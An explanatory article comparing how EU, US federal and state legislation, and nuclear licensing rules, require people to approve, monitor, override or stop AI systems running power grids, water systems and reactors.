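# How legislation defines human control of AI systems and refusal of human direction

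## What does it mean for a law to require human control of an AI system?

In legislation on artificial intelligence, human control means people's power to approve, change, override or stop what an AI system does. Legislators in the European Union, the US Congress and several American states have written or are drafting provisions that would require someone to preserve that power. Many of these provisions concern power grids, water works and other essential services. In 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney argued that California had no standard approach to human oversight of AI in such sectors, according to *SB 833* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill he wrote.

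California law defines an AI system as a machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Software that adjusts voltage on a regional power grid fits this definition well. Voltage has to stay within a narrow band, because motors overheat when it is too low and equipment burns out when it is too high. Control room operators keep it there by switching banks of capacitors, changing transformer settings and adjusting what generators supply. An AI system could read the grid's sensors, predict where the voltage will drift and work out which settings to change. A law could give people four different powers over such a system.

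### Approving, monitoring, overriding, stopping

Where people must approve actions beforehand, the system can only propose them. For example, it might recommend raising one transformer by one step, but nothing moves until someone accepts the recommendation. SB 833 would require a human to review and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out. Approval takes time, and voltage can drift within seconds. A person who must accept several hundred changes in a shift will either delay corrections that the grid needs or start accepting them unread. Under the bill, if oversight staff decide that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency instead reviews the system's past actions periodically. For a fast voltage system, that exception could easily become the norm.

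Monitoring an AI system does not in itself include the power to change what it does. An operator may see that the system keeps switching the same capacitor bank on and off but have no power to intervene. SB 833 would require monitoring in real time. The EU's counterpart is in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

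An override replaces or reverses one output and leaves the system running. For example, if the AI system lowers the voltage on a line that feeds a hospital, the control-room operator can restore the old setting while the system continues to manage the rest of the grid. Article 14 provides for the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, or to decide not to use the system at all in a particular situation. An override is useful only if it lasts, and a system that recalculates every few seconds may undo the correction on its next cycle.

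Stopping an AI system ends its control of the equipment, so the condition it leaves the equipment in matters. A voltage control system that halts halfway through a switching sequence can leave the grid worse off than if it had never started. Article 14 therefore provides for a "stop" button, or a similar procedure, that halts the system "in a safe state". On a grid, that might mean keeping the last good settings or handing over to conventional voltage regulators that follow fixed rules.

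A legislature can require any of these powers without the others. Article 14 covers monitoring, overriding and stopping. It requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm it separately. SB 833, as it stood in July 2025, required approval and monitoring but not a stop button. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, is almost entirely about stopping.

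### Who owes the duty

Article 14 starts with the developer, whom the EU law calls the "provider", because people can use a stop button only if the developer has built one. The developer must build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the infrastructure operator (the "deployer") to put in place, or do both. The online guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) requires the infrastructure operator to ensure that the people who oversee the system have the competence, training, authority and support they need. For the voltage system, the vendor supplies the manual setting and the stop procedure, and the electricity company staffs the desk with someone who knows how to use them and is allowed to.

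Article 14 gives the control-room operator the means to oversee the system but places no duty on that person. SB 833 goes further by requiring each agency to designate at least one employee as "oversight personnel", who would run the oversight mechanism, take annual training and assess the system every year. But the bill defines an "operator" as a state agency, so a private electricity company with the same voltage system would have no duties under it.

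A law can also impose duties on the government. Under the sponsor's text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before the bill's introduction, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a system down after a serious incident. The Secretary would then have to verify that the company had complied, by audit, inspection or similar means, and report to Congress on the order. If the company asked for reconsideration, the Secretary would have five days to answer, and an unanswered request would count as refused.

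None of these texts places a duty on the AI system. A legal duty works through consequences for whoever breaks it, such as a fine, a lost licence or a court order. An AI system has no money or licence to lose and cannot be a party in court. A company can bear a duty because it has assets, and managers who will change what they do if the fine is large enough. Legislators therefore treat a system's misbehaviour as an event and place the duty on a person or organisation close to the system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft in Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

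This approach can place the duty on someone who has only part of what is needed to meet it. The developer may know little about how an electricity company has configured the voltage system, and the electricity company usually cannot inspect the model's internal workings.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

Congress enacted the standard American definition of critical infrastructure in October 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. Subsection (e) of the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* defines the term as physical or virtual systems and assets that matter so much to the country that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on its security, its economy, or the health or safety of its people.

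The test is how much damage losing the asset would cause. It doesn't list sectors or set a threshold in customers or megawatts. A large regional grid would easily qualify, while one village's water pump probably wouldn't. The cases in between are harder, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists defining and identifying critical infrastructure among its areas of "enduring concern".

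The 2001 wording applies only to its own section of the Code, but other laws borrow it, including the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Kill Switch bill would amend that Act, so the bill's references to critical infrastructure would carry the same meaning. SB 833 has its own definition, which lists sixteen sectors, from dams to financial services, and covers what is vital to the state rather than the nation. It also adds "unintended use" to incapacity and destruction. This addition suits AI because a system can make working equipment do the wrong thing. For example, a voltage system that pushes a grid outside its limits has not disabled or destroyed it, at least at first.

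### How a provision fits together

A typical provision combines a definition, a trigger, a duty and a penalty. The Kill Switch bill has all four, and its reach depends mostly on the definitions. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a technology or a system that incorporates one, makes the technology available to third parties, and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

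In the grid example, the bill would not bind the electricity company, because it uses the voltage system but does not offer it to others. If the system runs on a very large model hosted by an AI company, that company may be covered, but if it runs on a small model that a vendor trained for the purpose, nobody would be covered. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the duty as one on "developers of the most powerful AI systems", but the test in the bill's text is who operates and sells a system, so it could cover a company that has not built anything.

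A trigger is an event that creates a duty. In this bill, the trigger is a "covered incident", such as sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down. A covered company would have to report the incident to the Secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Other duties need no trigger. For example, the company would have to maintain its shutdown capability at all times. The penalty is up to $2 million for each day of a violation, rising to $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions. It would not apply to a minor violation or technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovery.

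Changing one definition can determine whether a whole provision applies. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined that term in July 2026. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation no longer qualifies, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Because bad voltage can wreck equipment and black out a district, a vendor probably could not avoid Article 14 just by presenting the voltage system as a tool for cutting energy losses.

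### Statutes, bills, drafts and rules

A law can be in force for years before all of its duties apply. The AI Act, an EU regulation, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but no one can breach Article 14 until the Act's high-risk rules apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III, such as electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

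A bill is a text that a legislator has formally introduced. It binds nobody until both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. Most bills never become law. In September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had come out of committee and none had reached the House floor. That same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, which next happens in early January 2027. Lieu wants the Kill Switch bill passed before then. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

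A discussion draft is a proposal that its sponsors have circulated for comment but not yet introduced, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in a commentary on the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, came seven weeks after that draft.

The Kill Switch bill would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability through an agency rule, which is a binding requirement that a government body writes under a power granted by statute. The bill does not impose the requirement directly, but directs the Secretary to do so by rule within 90 days of enactment. The Secretary would also update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" every year, so the thresholds in the bill could change.

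### The main instruments in December 2026

Three American states have statutes on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists their main duties, which include publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents. None of the listed duties gives a person the power to approve, monitor, override or stop a system in use. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Congress could displace these laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, according to Broadband Breakfast. A revision that Rep. Lori Trahan outlined on 19 November would keep the more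 protective state laws.

In some of the federal proposals, control has a different meaning. Hashim and colleagues report that Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government to approve a model before its release. This would determine whether the model can reach the market, but it would not give control-room staff a say over a change in voltage. Under the SAFE AI Act, a federal centre for AI standards could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

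| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Who must comply | Which of the four powers | Status in December 2026, or on the date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | EU | Developers and infrastructure operators, for high-risk systems | Monitor, override, stop | In force; applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) and 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| SB 833 | California | State agencies and their oversight staff | Approve (with an exception), monitor | Bill; past the Senate 37–0 and before an Assembly committee on 16 July 2025 |
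| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | US | Companies that offer the largest AI systems and earn $500 million or more from them | Stop | Bill; in House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | US | Frontier developers | None; transparency, audits, incident reports | Bill; revision outlined in November |
| MONITOR Act | US | Developers of advanced models | None; government approval before release | Bill |
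| SAFE AI Act | US | Frontier developers | Unspecified "human oversight", if the regulator requires it | Discussion draft |
| SB 53 | California | Frontier developers | None; publication and reporting | In force |
| RAISE Act | New York | Large frontier developers | None; publication and reporting | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Large frontier developers | None; publication, reporting and audits | Enacted; takes effect at the start of 2027 |

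## What must people be able to do when AI helps run power, water or transport?

Of the laws enacted so far, the EU's AI Act has the most complete list of what people in a control room must be able to do. California's legislature considered two bills with stricter rules on prior approval but passed neither. Montana's legislature passed a law on AI in critical infrastructure after removing the requirement that people be able to switch the AI off.

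### Which infrastructure uses the EU treats as high-risk

The duties in Article 14 apply only to high-risk systems, and Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 of the annex covers AI systems that serve as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Software that drafts electricity bills is not covered because it has no safety function, even though it is used in a listed sector.

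The Act's preamble gives two examples of safety components: systems that monitor water pressure, and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity. It also describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". A water main still carries water when its pressure monitor fails, but a grid cannot run for long without voltage control, so an electricity company might argue that its voltage controller is not a safety component. That argument is probably weak, because a preamble cannot override the articles of an EU regulation, and the definition in the articles includes components whose failure endangers health and safety.

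Road traffic is the only form of transport that point 2 mentions. An AI system that sets a city's traffic lights could fall under point 2. Separate EU safety laws cover trains and aircraft, and the AI Act's requirements apply to them only when the Commission writes those requirements into its rules under those laws.

A developer can also keep a listed system out of the high-risk class by showing that it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. For example, a tool that converts inspectors' handwritten notes about a gas pipeline into a standard format would probably be exempt.

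### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

The fourth paragraph of Article 14 lists five things that the people who oversee a system must be able to do, and the developer must supply the system in a form that makes them possible. All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so software for a small pumping station could come with simpler controls than software for a national grid. A developer could also use the phrase to argue that a missing control was not appropriate, and a regulator would have to settle the matter case by case.

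Item (a) is about understanding the system's capacities and limitations well enough to notice when something is wrong. For the voltage system, a relevant limitation might be that its training data came from a grid with few rooftop solar panels. It could then misjudge a sunny afternoon, when thousands of panels push power back up the lines. The control-room operator needs to know on which days to distrust the system, but not how its neural network works. Only the developer has that information at the start, and Article 13 requires the developer to put it in the instructions for use.

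Under item (b), overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations that a person then acts on. This is an odd requirement for a product, since no developer can guarantee that a person stays aware. Developers can design against the bias, for instance by showing the raw sensor readings beside each recommendation. Awareness is also a weak safeguard, because someone who knows about automation bias may still accept a bad setting during a night shift.

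Item (c) requires that people can interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available. Suppose the voltage system displays "0.97" next to a line. Engineers often express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, so 0.97 could mean that the line is 3% low, or it could be the model's confidence in its recommendation. A control-room operator who mistakes a low voltage for high confidence will be reassured when they should have checked the line.

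Item (d) covers overriding the system and choosing not to use it. Before a severe storm, for example, the control room could put the grid on manual control for the night. The Act does not require the overseer to give a reason, and it does not expressly protect an employee whose manager dislikes frequent overrides. One version of a California bill tried to add such protection.

Item (e) covers intervention and the stop button. The Act does not define the safe state that a stop must reach, and the right one differs from site to site. Traffic lights can fall back to flashing amber. A safe state is harder to choose for water systems. If the AI halts with an inlet valve open, a tank may overflow, and if the valve slams shut, the pressure surge can burst a pipe. The developer of a general-purpose pump controller cannot know which is worse at a given plant, so in practice it will have to agree on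 the safe state with the infrastructure operator before installation.

Article 14 sets no time limit for an override or a stop. A procedure that takes two phone calls and ten minutes may be adequate for a reservoir that fills over several days, but on a power grid the damage could happen before the procedure is finished.

### What the infrastructure operator must do, and from when

Under Article 26, the infrastructure operator must assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system runs, and keep the logs under the operator's control for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

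Under Article 26, if an infrastructure operator has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use. An electricity company that suspends an AI controller must still control voltage, so suspension is workable only if the company has kept another way of doing this and staff who remember how to use it. Article 26 does not explicitly require either.

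None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them. The final text appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the new Article 113, sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections contain the rules on what is high-risk as well as Articles 14 and 26, so the duties of developers and infrastructure operators will start together.

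Even after the new date, Article 14 may not cover some controllers. As adopted in 2024, the Act generally exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the rules began to apply, unless their design later changed significantly. If the same exemption holds for the new date, an electricity company that installs a controller in autumn 2027 could run it for years without Article 14 applying.

### SB 833: approval unless it disrupts

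Unlike Article 14, SB 833 would have required people to approve an infrastructure system's actions in advance. McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025 as a single sentence declaring an intention to stop AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight. The duties to monitor in real time and to approve each action were added in March.

The exception to prior approval changed between March and July. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB833 Compare Versions* reproduces the March text, which exempted an existing automated decision system if human oversight would cause an immediate pause that would "destabilize that system". In July, McNerney accepted the "substantially disruptive" test instead. The new exception is narrower in that it removes only prior approval, whereas the March exemption also removed real-time monitoring. It is otherwise much wider,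 because it covers new systems as well as existing ones and because a delay can disrupt a system without destabilising it.

The agency's own oversight personnel would decide whether approval is too disruptive, without needing anyone's permission. The bill does not define how much disruption is substantial, and it sets no interval for the periodic review that replaces approval, so an agency could review its system's actions every hour or every year. The same employees would judge once a year whether the agency had complied with the law and send a summary of their findings to the state's Department of Technology, but the bill has no penalty for an agency that does not comply.

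The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the exception as a way to let each agency suit its own circumstances, which is convincing for some uses. Caltrans, the state transport department, has pilot corridors where AI-powered traffic signals adjust their timing to live traffic. If a person had to approve each adjustment, the signals would lose most of their value, and a weekly review would probably catch a bad pattern soon enough. But the bill applies the same test to a system that opens the gates of a dam, where one wrong action could flood people downstream and a later review would only establish what had happened.

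Agencies might also judge themselves leniently. The Department of Technology had asked 204 state bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, and all 198 that replied said they used none. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the broad and growing use of AI in the agencies that manage critical infrastructure. The survey's definition may partly explain the result, because it concerned decisions with legal or similar effects on people, such as access to housing or credit.

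### Why only state agencies

The legislative analyses say that the bill would have applied only to state agencies, but they don't explain why. The most likely reason is administrative. The bill would have added its rules to the Government Code, and it relied on the Department of Technology to train the staff. Such training is much easier to arrange for public employees than for those of private companies.

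The limit leaves out much of the infrastructure the bill's supporters had in mind. One of the committee's examples of AI on the grid is the California Independent System Operator, which manages the high-voltage network and has begun using machine learning to forecast demand and solar output. The operator is a nonprofit corporation, so it probably would not count as a state agency. The Department of Water Resources, which runs the state's largest system of aqueducts and pumps, clearly would count.

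For ten days in July 2025, the bill covered private companies. CalMatters' record of SB 833 includes a version dated 7 July that required "any entity" whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure to report harmful AI events. Entities had to report within four hours if the event posed an urgent, continuing threat to the public, and the penalty for not reporting was at most $500 for every seven days. Industry groups led by TechNet, a trade association, objected that companies would have to give the state confidential information and that many businesses could not tell whether the bill covered them. McNerney removed the reporting system, partly because it might have conflicted with related bills, and the committee thought this had addressed the industry's main concern.

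The definition of critical infrastructure that the committee considered on 16 July included "unintended use". The text printed the next day contains the words "but not unintended use", which would exclude the case that matters most for AI. This may be a drafting error, because the Assembly's next analysis, in August, still described unintended use as included.

### How SB 833 stalled

Nobody voted against SB 833 in any committee or on the Senate floor. After the privacy committee approved it 15–0, it went to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, whose analysis put the Department of Technology's costs at $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that. The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend about $4.6 million in the first year. The total for all agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars a year, depending on how many used AI and how much work each system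 needed.

On 20 August 2025 the committee placed SB 833 on its suspense file, where it collects expensive bills before deciding which may go forward. The bill required agencies to have human oversight in place by 1 July 2026, but that date passed while it was still on the file. On 13 August 2026 the committee blocked it from going forward. No reason is recorded, though cost is the obvious explanation. The bill lapsed when the legislature's two-year session ended on 30 November 2026, so reviving it would require a new bill.

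Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had argued that a single serious incident would cost far more than the bill, because "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure". That argument is fair for dams and power lines but less persuasive for traffic signals or a tool that sorts satellite images of orchards. The bill would have made agencies pay for human oversight of any AI system that helped manage critical infrastructure, whatever the risk.

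### SB 1011 and the recloser problem

McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 1011, a bill about power and gas alone. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, reported that the Assembly had held up the first attempt. SB 1011 covered the utilities themselves, both private and public, and was much more demanding than SB 833.

The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) describes rules that would have required every utility using an automated decision system to have a process for qualified staff to override or change its output. For high-risk systems, a person would have needed to review and approve each outcome, with a licensed engineer doing so for engineering decisions. These systems could not have carried out actions or updated records on their own. Before using one, a utility would have had to file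 a safety plan with its regulator. The rules would also have required the utility to run the system in a "staging mode" for 18 months, or for a period that the regulator chose, while people audited and approved every change.

If a high-risk system contributed to an incident, the utility would have had 24 hours to report it and 30 days to submit a root-cause analysis. CalMatters' *SB 1011* lists an interruption affecting more than 500 customers as one of the triggers. The bill would also have required utilities to give unions and affected workers 180 days' notice before bringing in a system that materially changed their work, and to try retraining or redeployment before laying people off.

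The definition was the problem because an automated decision system did not have to involve AI, and "high-risk" included any system that issued operational actions such as switching or isolating a fault. This describes an automatic recloser, a device that utilities have used on power lines for decades. When a branch brushes against a line, the recloser cuts the power, checks whether the fault has cleared, and restores the supply if it has. This can take a few seconds, so the recloser could not do its job if a person had to approve each step. The committee pointed out that the bill would also cover the valves that shut off gas in an earthquake and the systems that gather sensor readings for control rooms.

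The bill did not make clear whether these rules applied to equipment already in service. If they did, a utility might have had to put its reclosers through 18 months of staging. The committee warned that this could stop utilities from complying with their own wildfire plans. It also noted that the reporting rule might be looser than the existing one, which requires utilities to report certain serious incidents within two hours during working hours and within four hours at other times.

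The California Municipal Utilities Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems, which was only a slight exaggeration. But the unions that sponsored the bill also had a real concern, which the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) quotes at length. They argued that small errors in maps, system records or control recommendations can lead to a wildfire or a gas leak, and that utilities could lose the engineers who know how to catch such errors. For example, a crew that trusts a wrong map may start work on a live line.

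### From a statute to a regulator's standards

The energy committee approved the bill 13–3 on 13 April 2026, on the understanding that McNerney would rewrite it. The new version dropped automated decision systems and regulated "artificial intelligence models", using the state's existing definition of AI. It left most of the rules to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private utilities and would have to adopt standards by 1 January 2028. The commission could also prohibit a model that would harm safe, reliable and affordable service. Publicly owned electric utilities would have to adopt policies consistent with the commission's standards.

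For a few weeks, the bill also described what human review requires, in more detail than Article 14 does. Reviewers had to have relevant expertise and enough information, time and access to data to evaluate the output. They had to be free to reject, modify or defer it "without adverse consequence to the reviewer". The utility could not subject them to a workflow, performance target or other pressure that made rejection impractical. A utility would fail this last condition if it tied a control-room operator's bonus to clearing a queue of recommendations, even if the operator had a working override button.

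The privacy committee passed this version 7–2 on 20 April. The Senate Committee on Appropriations removed the four conditions on 14 May and approved the bill 5–2. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1011* (2026) gives flexibility for the commission and lower costs as the reasons. The amendments cut the commission's expected spending from about $1.4 million a year to the high hundreds of thousands. Customers of California's private utilities would pay this through their rates, so the saving of perhaps half a million dollars a year would be spread across them.

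Under the remaining text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1011*, the commission had to require human review and approval for any use of AI that was "high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact". The commission would decide which uses those were and how many staff a utility needed for the review to be meaningful. The bill no longer gave an explicit right to override, and it had never called for a stop button. The commission could have added both to its standards, or it could have required little more than a signature.

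There was a good argument for leaving this to the regulator. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) says that AI models differ widely and that the commission might have to judge the right amount of review case by case. A commission that hears from grid engineers can treat a wildfire camera and a voltage controller differently. Statutes make such distinctions badly, as the recloser had shown. The commission already has broad power to regulate utility safety, so it could probably write these standards without a new law. The bill would mainly have added a deadline and a list of topics to cover. It was also unclear whether the commission knew which AI models the utilities were using.

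Opponents were not satisfied, arguing that the commission was not equipped to regulate AI models and might obstruct useful ones. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the new definition was still so broad that it probably covered power plant controls and outage management systems that utilities had used for decades. A simple recloser follows a fixed rule, so it arguably does not "infer" and would have fallen outside the new definition, but it is less clear whether software that estimates where a fault is would have too. The Southern California Public Power Authority, whose members are governed by locally elected boards, did not want the commission's rules extended to them, especially to utilities that use no AI.

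The full Senate never voted on the bill. On 28 May 2026 it moved to the inactive file at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011*. The inactive file holds bills that have reached the floor but that their authors do not want to bring to a vote, at least for now. The record does not include a reason for the request. McNerney did not bring the bill back, and like SB 833, it lapsed when the session ended.

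### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's SB 212, which became law in April 2025, mainly limits the government. Any state restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that burden fundamental rights, and many laws fail it.

The bill as introduced also required operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to be able to disable the AI system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Before a full shutdown, they had to consider what disruption might follow. They also had to maintain a risk management policy, with a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI, and to review and test that policy every year. These requirements resembled the stop in Article 14 but went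 further in one way, because an annual test would show whether staff could still run the facility by hand.

The enacted version keeps only the duty to have a risk management policy, and weakens it. The infrastructure operator must develop a reasonable policy after it deploys the system, taking account of a recognised framework such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. The enacted version drops the duties to maintain a shutdown capability, to return to human control and to test the fallback each year. A policy that closely follows the NIST framework may well include a way to switch the system off, but the law does not require one.

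The Act could also make stricter rules harder to pass. If Montana later required a person to approve each action of a grid controller, a company might challenge the rule as a restriction on its use of computing. The state would probably argue that preventing blackouts is a compelling interest, and it might well win, but it would still have to show that a less restrictive rule would not be enough.

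The idea has spread beyond Montana. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, has published its own Right to Compute Act, and Ohio legislators introduced a similar measure, House Bill 392, in 2025. A state that copies Montana's law as enacted gets the limits on government and the risk policy, but not the shutdown provision in the original bill.

### One grid controller under each regime

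Suppose a private electricity company lets the voltage system change transformer and capacitor settings by itself, about every ten seconds. A faulty sensor then indicates that the voltage is too high, and the system starts lowering it across a whole district.

| Regime | Does it cover this controller? | What it requires, or would have required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, if the controller is a safety component | Trained staff who can understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop it, with a safe state after a stop | In force; these duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
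| SB 833 (California) | No, because the company is private | For a state agency: real-time monitoring, and approval of each action or periodic review | Lapsed |
| SB 1011 as introduced (California) | Yes | An override, approval of each action, a safety plan and 18 months of staging | Amended in April 2026 |
| SB 1011 as amended (California) | Yes | Whatever human review the Public Utilities Commission chose to require | Lapsed |
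| SB 212 as introduced (Montana) | Yes | A way to disable the AI and return to human control, and a fallback tested every year | Amended before passage |
| SB 212 as enacted (Montana) | Probably | A risk management policy | In force |

Under the EU rules, the system would keep running until someone noticed the falling voltage. The control-room operator would then need to recognise that the sensor was at fault, restore the old settings and, if the system lowered the voltage again on its next cycle, stop it. The outcome depends on how quickly the operator reacts. The law requires that the controls exist and that a trained person is responsible for using them.

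SB 1011 as introduced would have kept the first wrong change from taking effect until a person approved it. That is stronger protection in principle, but at one change every ten seconds, the control-room operator would have had to approve 2,880 changes in an eight-hour shift and would probably have approved the bad ones too. A utility facing that rule would more likely have gone back to conventional regulators with fixed settings, which may be what some of the bill's supporters wanted.

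If a state agency ran the same controller under SB 833, its oversight staff would almost certainly find prior approval too disruptive. Someone would still have to watch the system in real time, but the bill would not guarantee that person a way to correct it. In Montana, the outcome would depend on what the company chose to put in its policy.

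## What limits apply to AI in nuclear facilities and nuclear weapons?

American rules on who may control a nuclear reactor were written long before modern AI and don't mention AI, but they are stricter than any that apply to the voltage system described above. No federal or state bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to propose banning AI at or near nuclear sites. The closest federal bill, the ATOMIC Act, would have government laboratories test AI models for nuclear risks. Several bills in Congress go further on nuclear weapons and would forbid AI from deciding to launch them.

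### What "near a nuclear facility" could mean

A ban on AI near a nuclear facility could concern physical distance, network connections, control over equipment or access to nuclear knowledge. Each would need its own law, and a rule about one may not affect the others.

Physical distance is the most literal way to separate AI from nuclear facilities, and probably the least useful. A data centre beside a reactor may buy the reactor's electricity without any link between its computers and the plant's controls. A model running across the country would be more dangerous if someone had connected it to a cooling pump. Federal policy also favours putting AI and nuclear facilities together. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres and new power generation, including the Savannah River Site, which used to make plutonium for nuclear weapons.

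A kind of distance rule already exists, because every civil reactor has an exclusion area around it where the company that runs the plant must have the authority to control all activity and remove people and property. The company may allow unrelated activities there, such as a data centre, if they pose no significant hazard to the public, but it can also refuse them.

A limit on network connections would determine whether an AI system can exchange data with the plant's computers. It would not by itself keep AI from controlling equipment, because a company could install an AI controller on a computer inside the plant that has no outside connection. A model that receives sensor readings but cannot send commands cannot move anything itself, though its advice could still mislead the person who reads it.

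A chatbot could help someone enrich uranium without being connected to any nuclear equipment, so the risk of AI sharing nuclear knowledge is separate from the risk of AI controlling a plant. An amendment that U.S. Rep. Bob Latta filed in June 2026 makes a similar distinction in its definition of an AI security risk, which lists help with nuclear and other weapons in one paragraph and "loss of operational control over critical infrastructure" in the next.

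The AI Now Institute is campaigning for a ban on AI in nuclear licensing paperwork. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI is too inaccurate for licensing, in which a company must show that it can control a plant's risks over its lifetime. An error at that stage could last for decades, because engineers build and run the plant according to the approved documents. The proposal is not a bill, and it would not affect control-room software.

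The state bill that came closest to addressing AI in nuclear facilities was California's SB 1011, the measure on AI in power infrastructure that DiFeliciantonio reported on. It did not single out nuclear plants, but it would have covered Pacific Gas and Electric, the private utility that owns Diablo Canyon, the only nuclear power plant still running in California.

A state that wanted to go further would have trouble in court. Congress found in the U.S. Code that the use of nuclear material "must be regulated in the national interest" and to protect public health and safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that nuclear safety is a federal matter, but that states may regulate nuclear plants for economic reasons. A California law that kept AI out of Diablo Canyon's control room to prevent accidents would probably fail, while a law that stopped the company from charging customers for the software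 might survive.

### Who may operate a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civil reactors in the United States. Its main rules on human control are in section 50.54 of its regulations, which sets conditions for every power reactor licence. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months, so the long-standing rules described here may change.

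The rules are about reactivity, which measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. A reactor's power stays constant when reactivity is zero and rises when it is positive. Control-room operators reduce reactivity by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, or by adding boron to the cooling water. The NRC defines a reactor's "controls" as the apparatus whose manipulation directly affects its reactivity or power level.

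Under paragraph (i), the company may not let anyone without an NRC operator or senior operator licence manipulate the controls, apart from a few exceptions such as supervised trainees. Under paragraph (j), a technician may adjust other equipment that can affect reactivity only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is at the controls. In a pressurised water reactor, for example, equipment that sends colder water into the steam generators also cools the reactor's own water, which becomes denser and slows neutrons more effectively, so the power rises.

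This approval must come first, with no exception like SB 833's for approval that would be "substantially disruptive". In an emergency, the company may depart from its licence conditions to protect the public, but a senior operator must still approve the departure.

Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Under paragraphs (l) and (m), senior operators direct the work, and each shift has a minimum size. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators, and a plant running two reactors from a single control room needs two senior operators and three operators. A senior operator must also be in the control room whenever a reactor is running.

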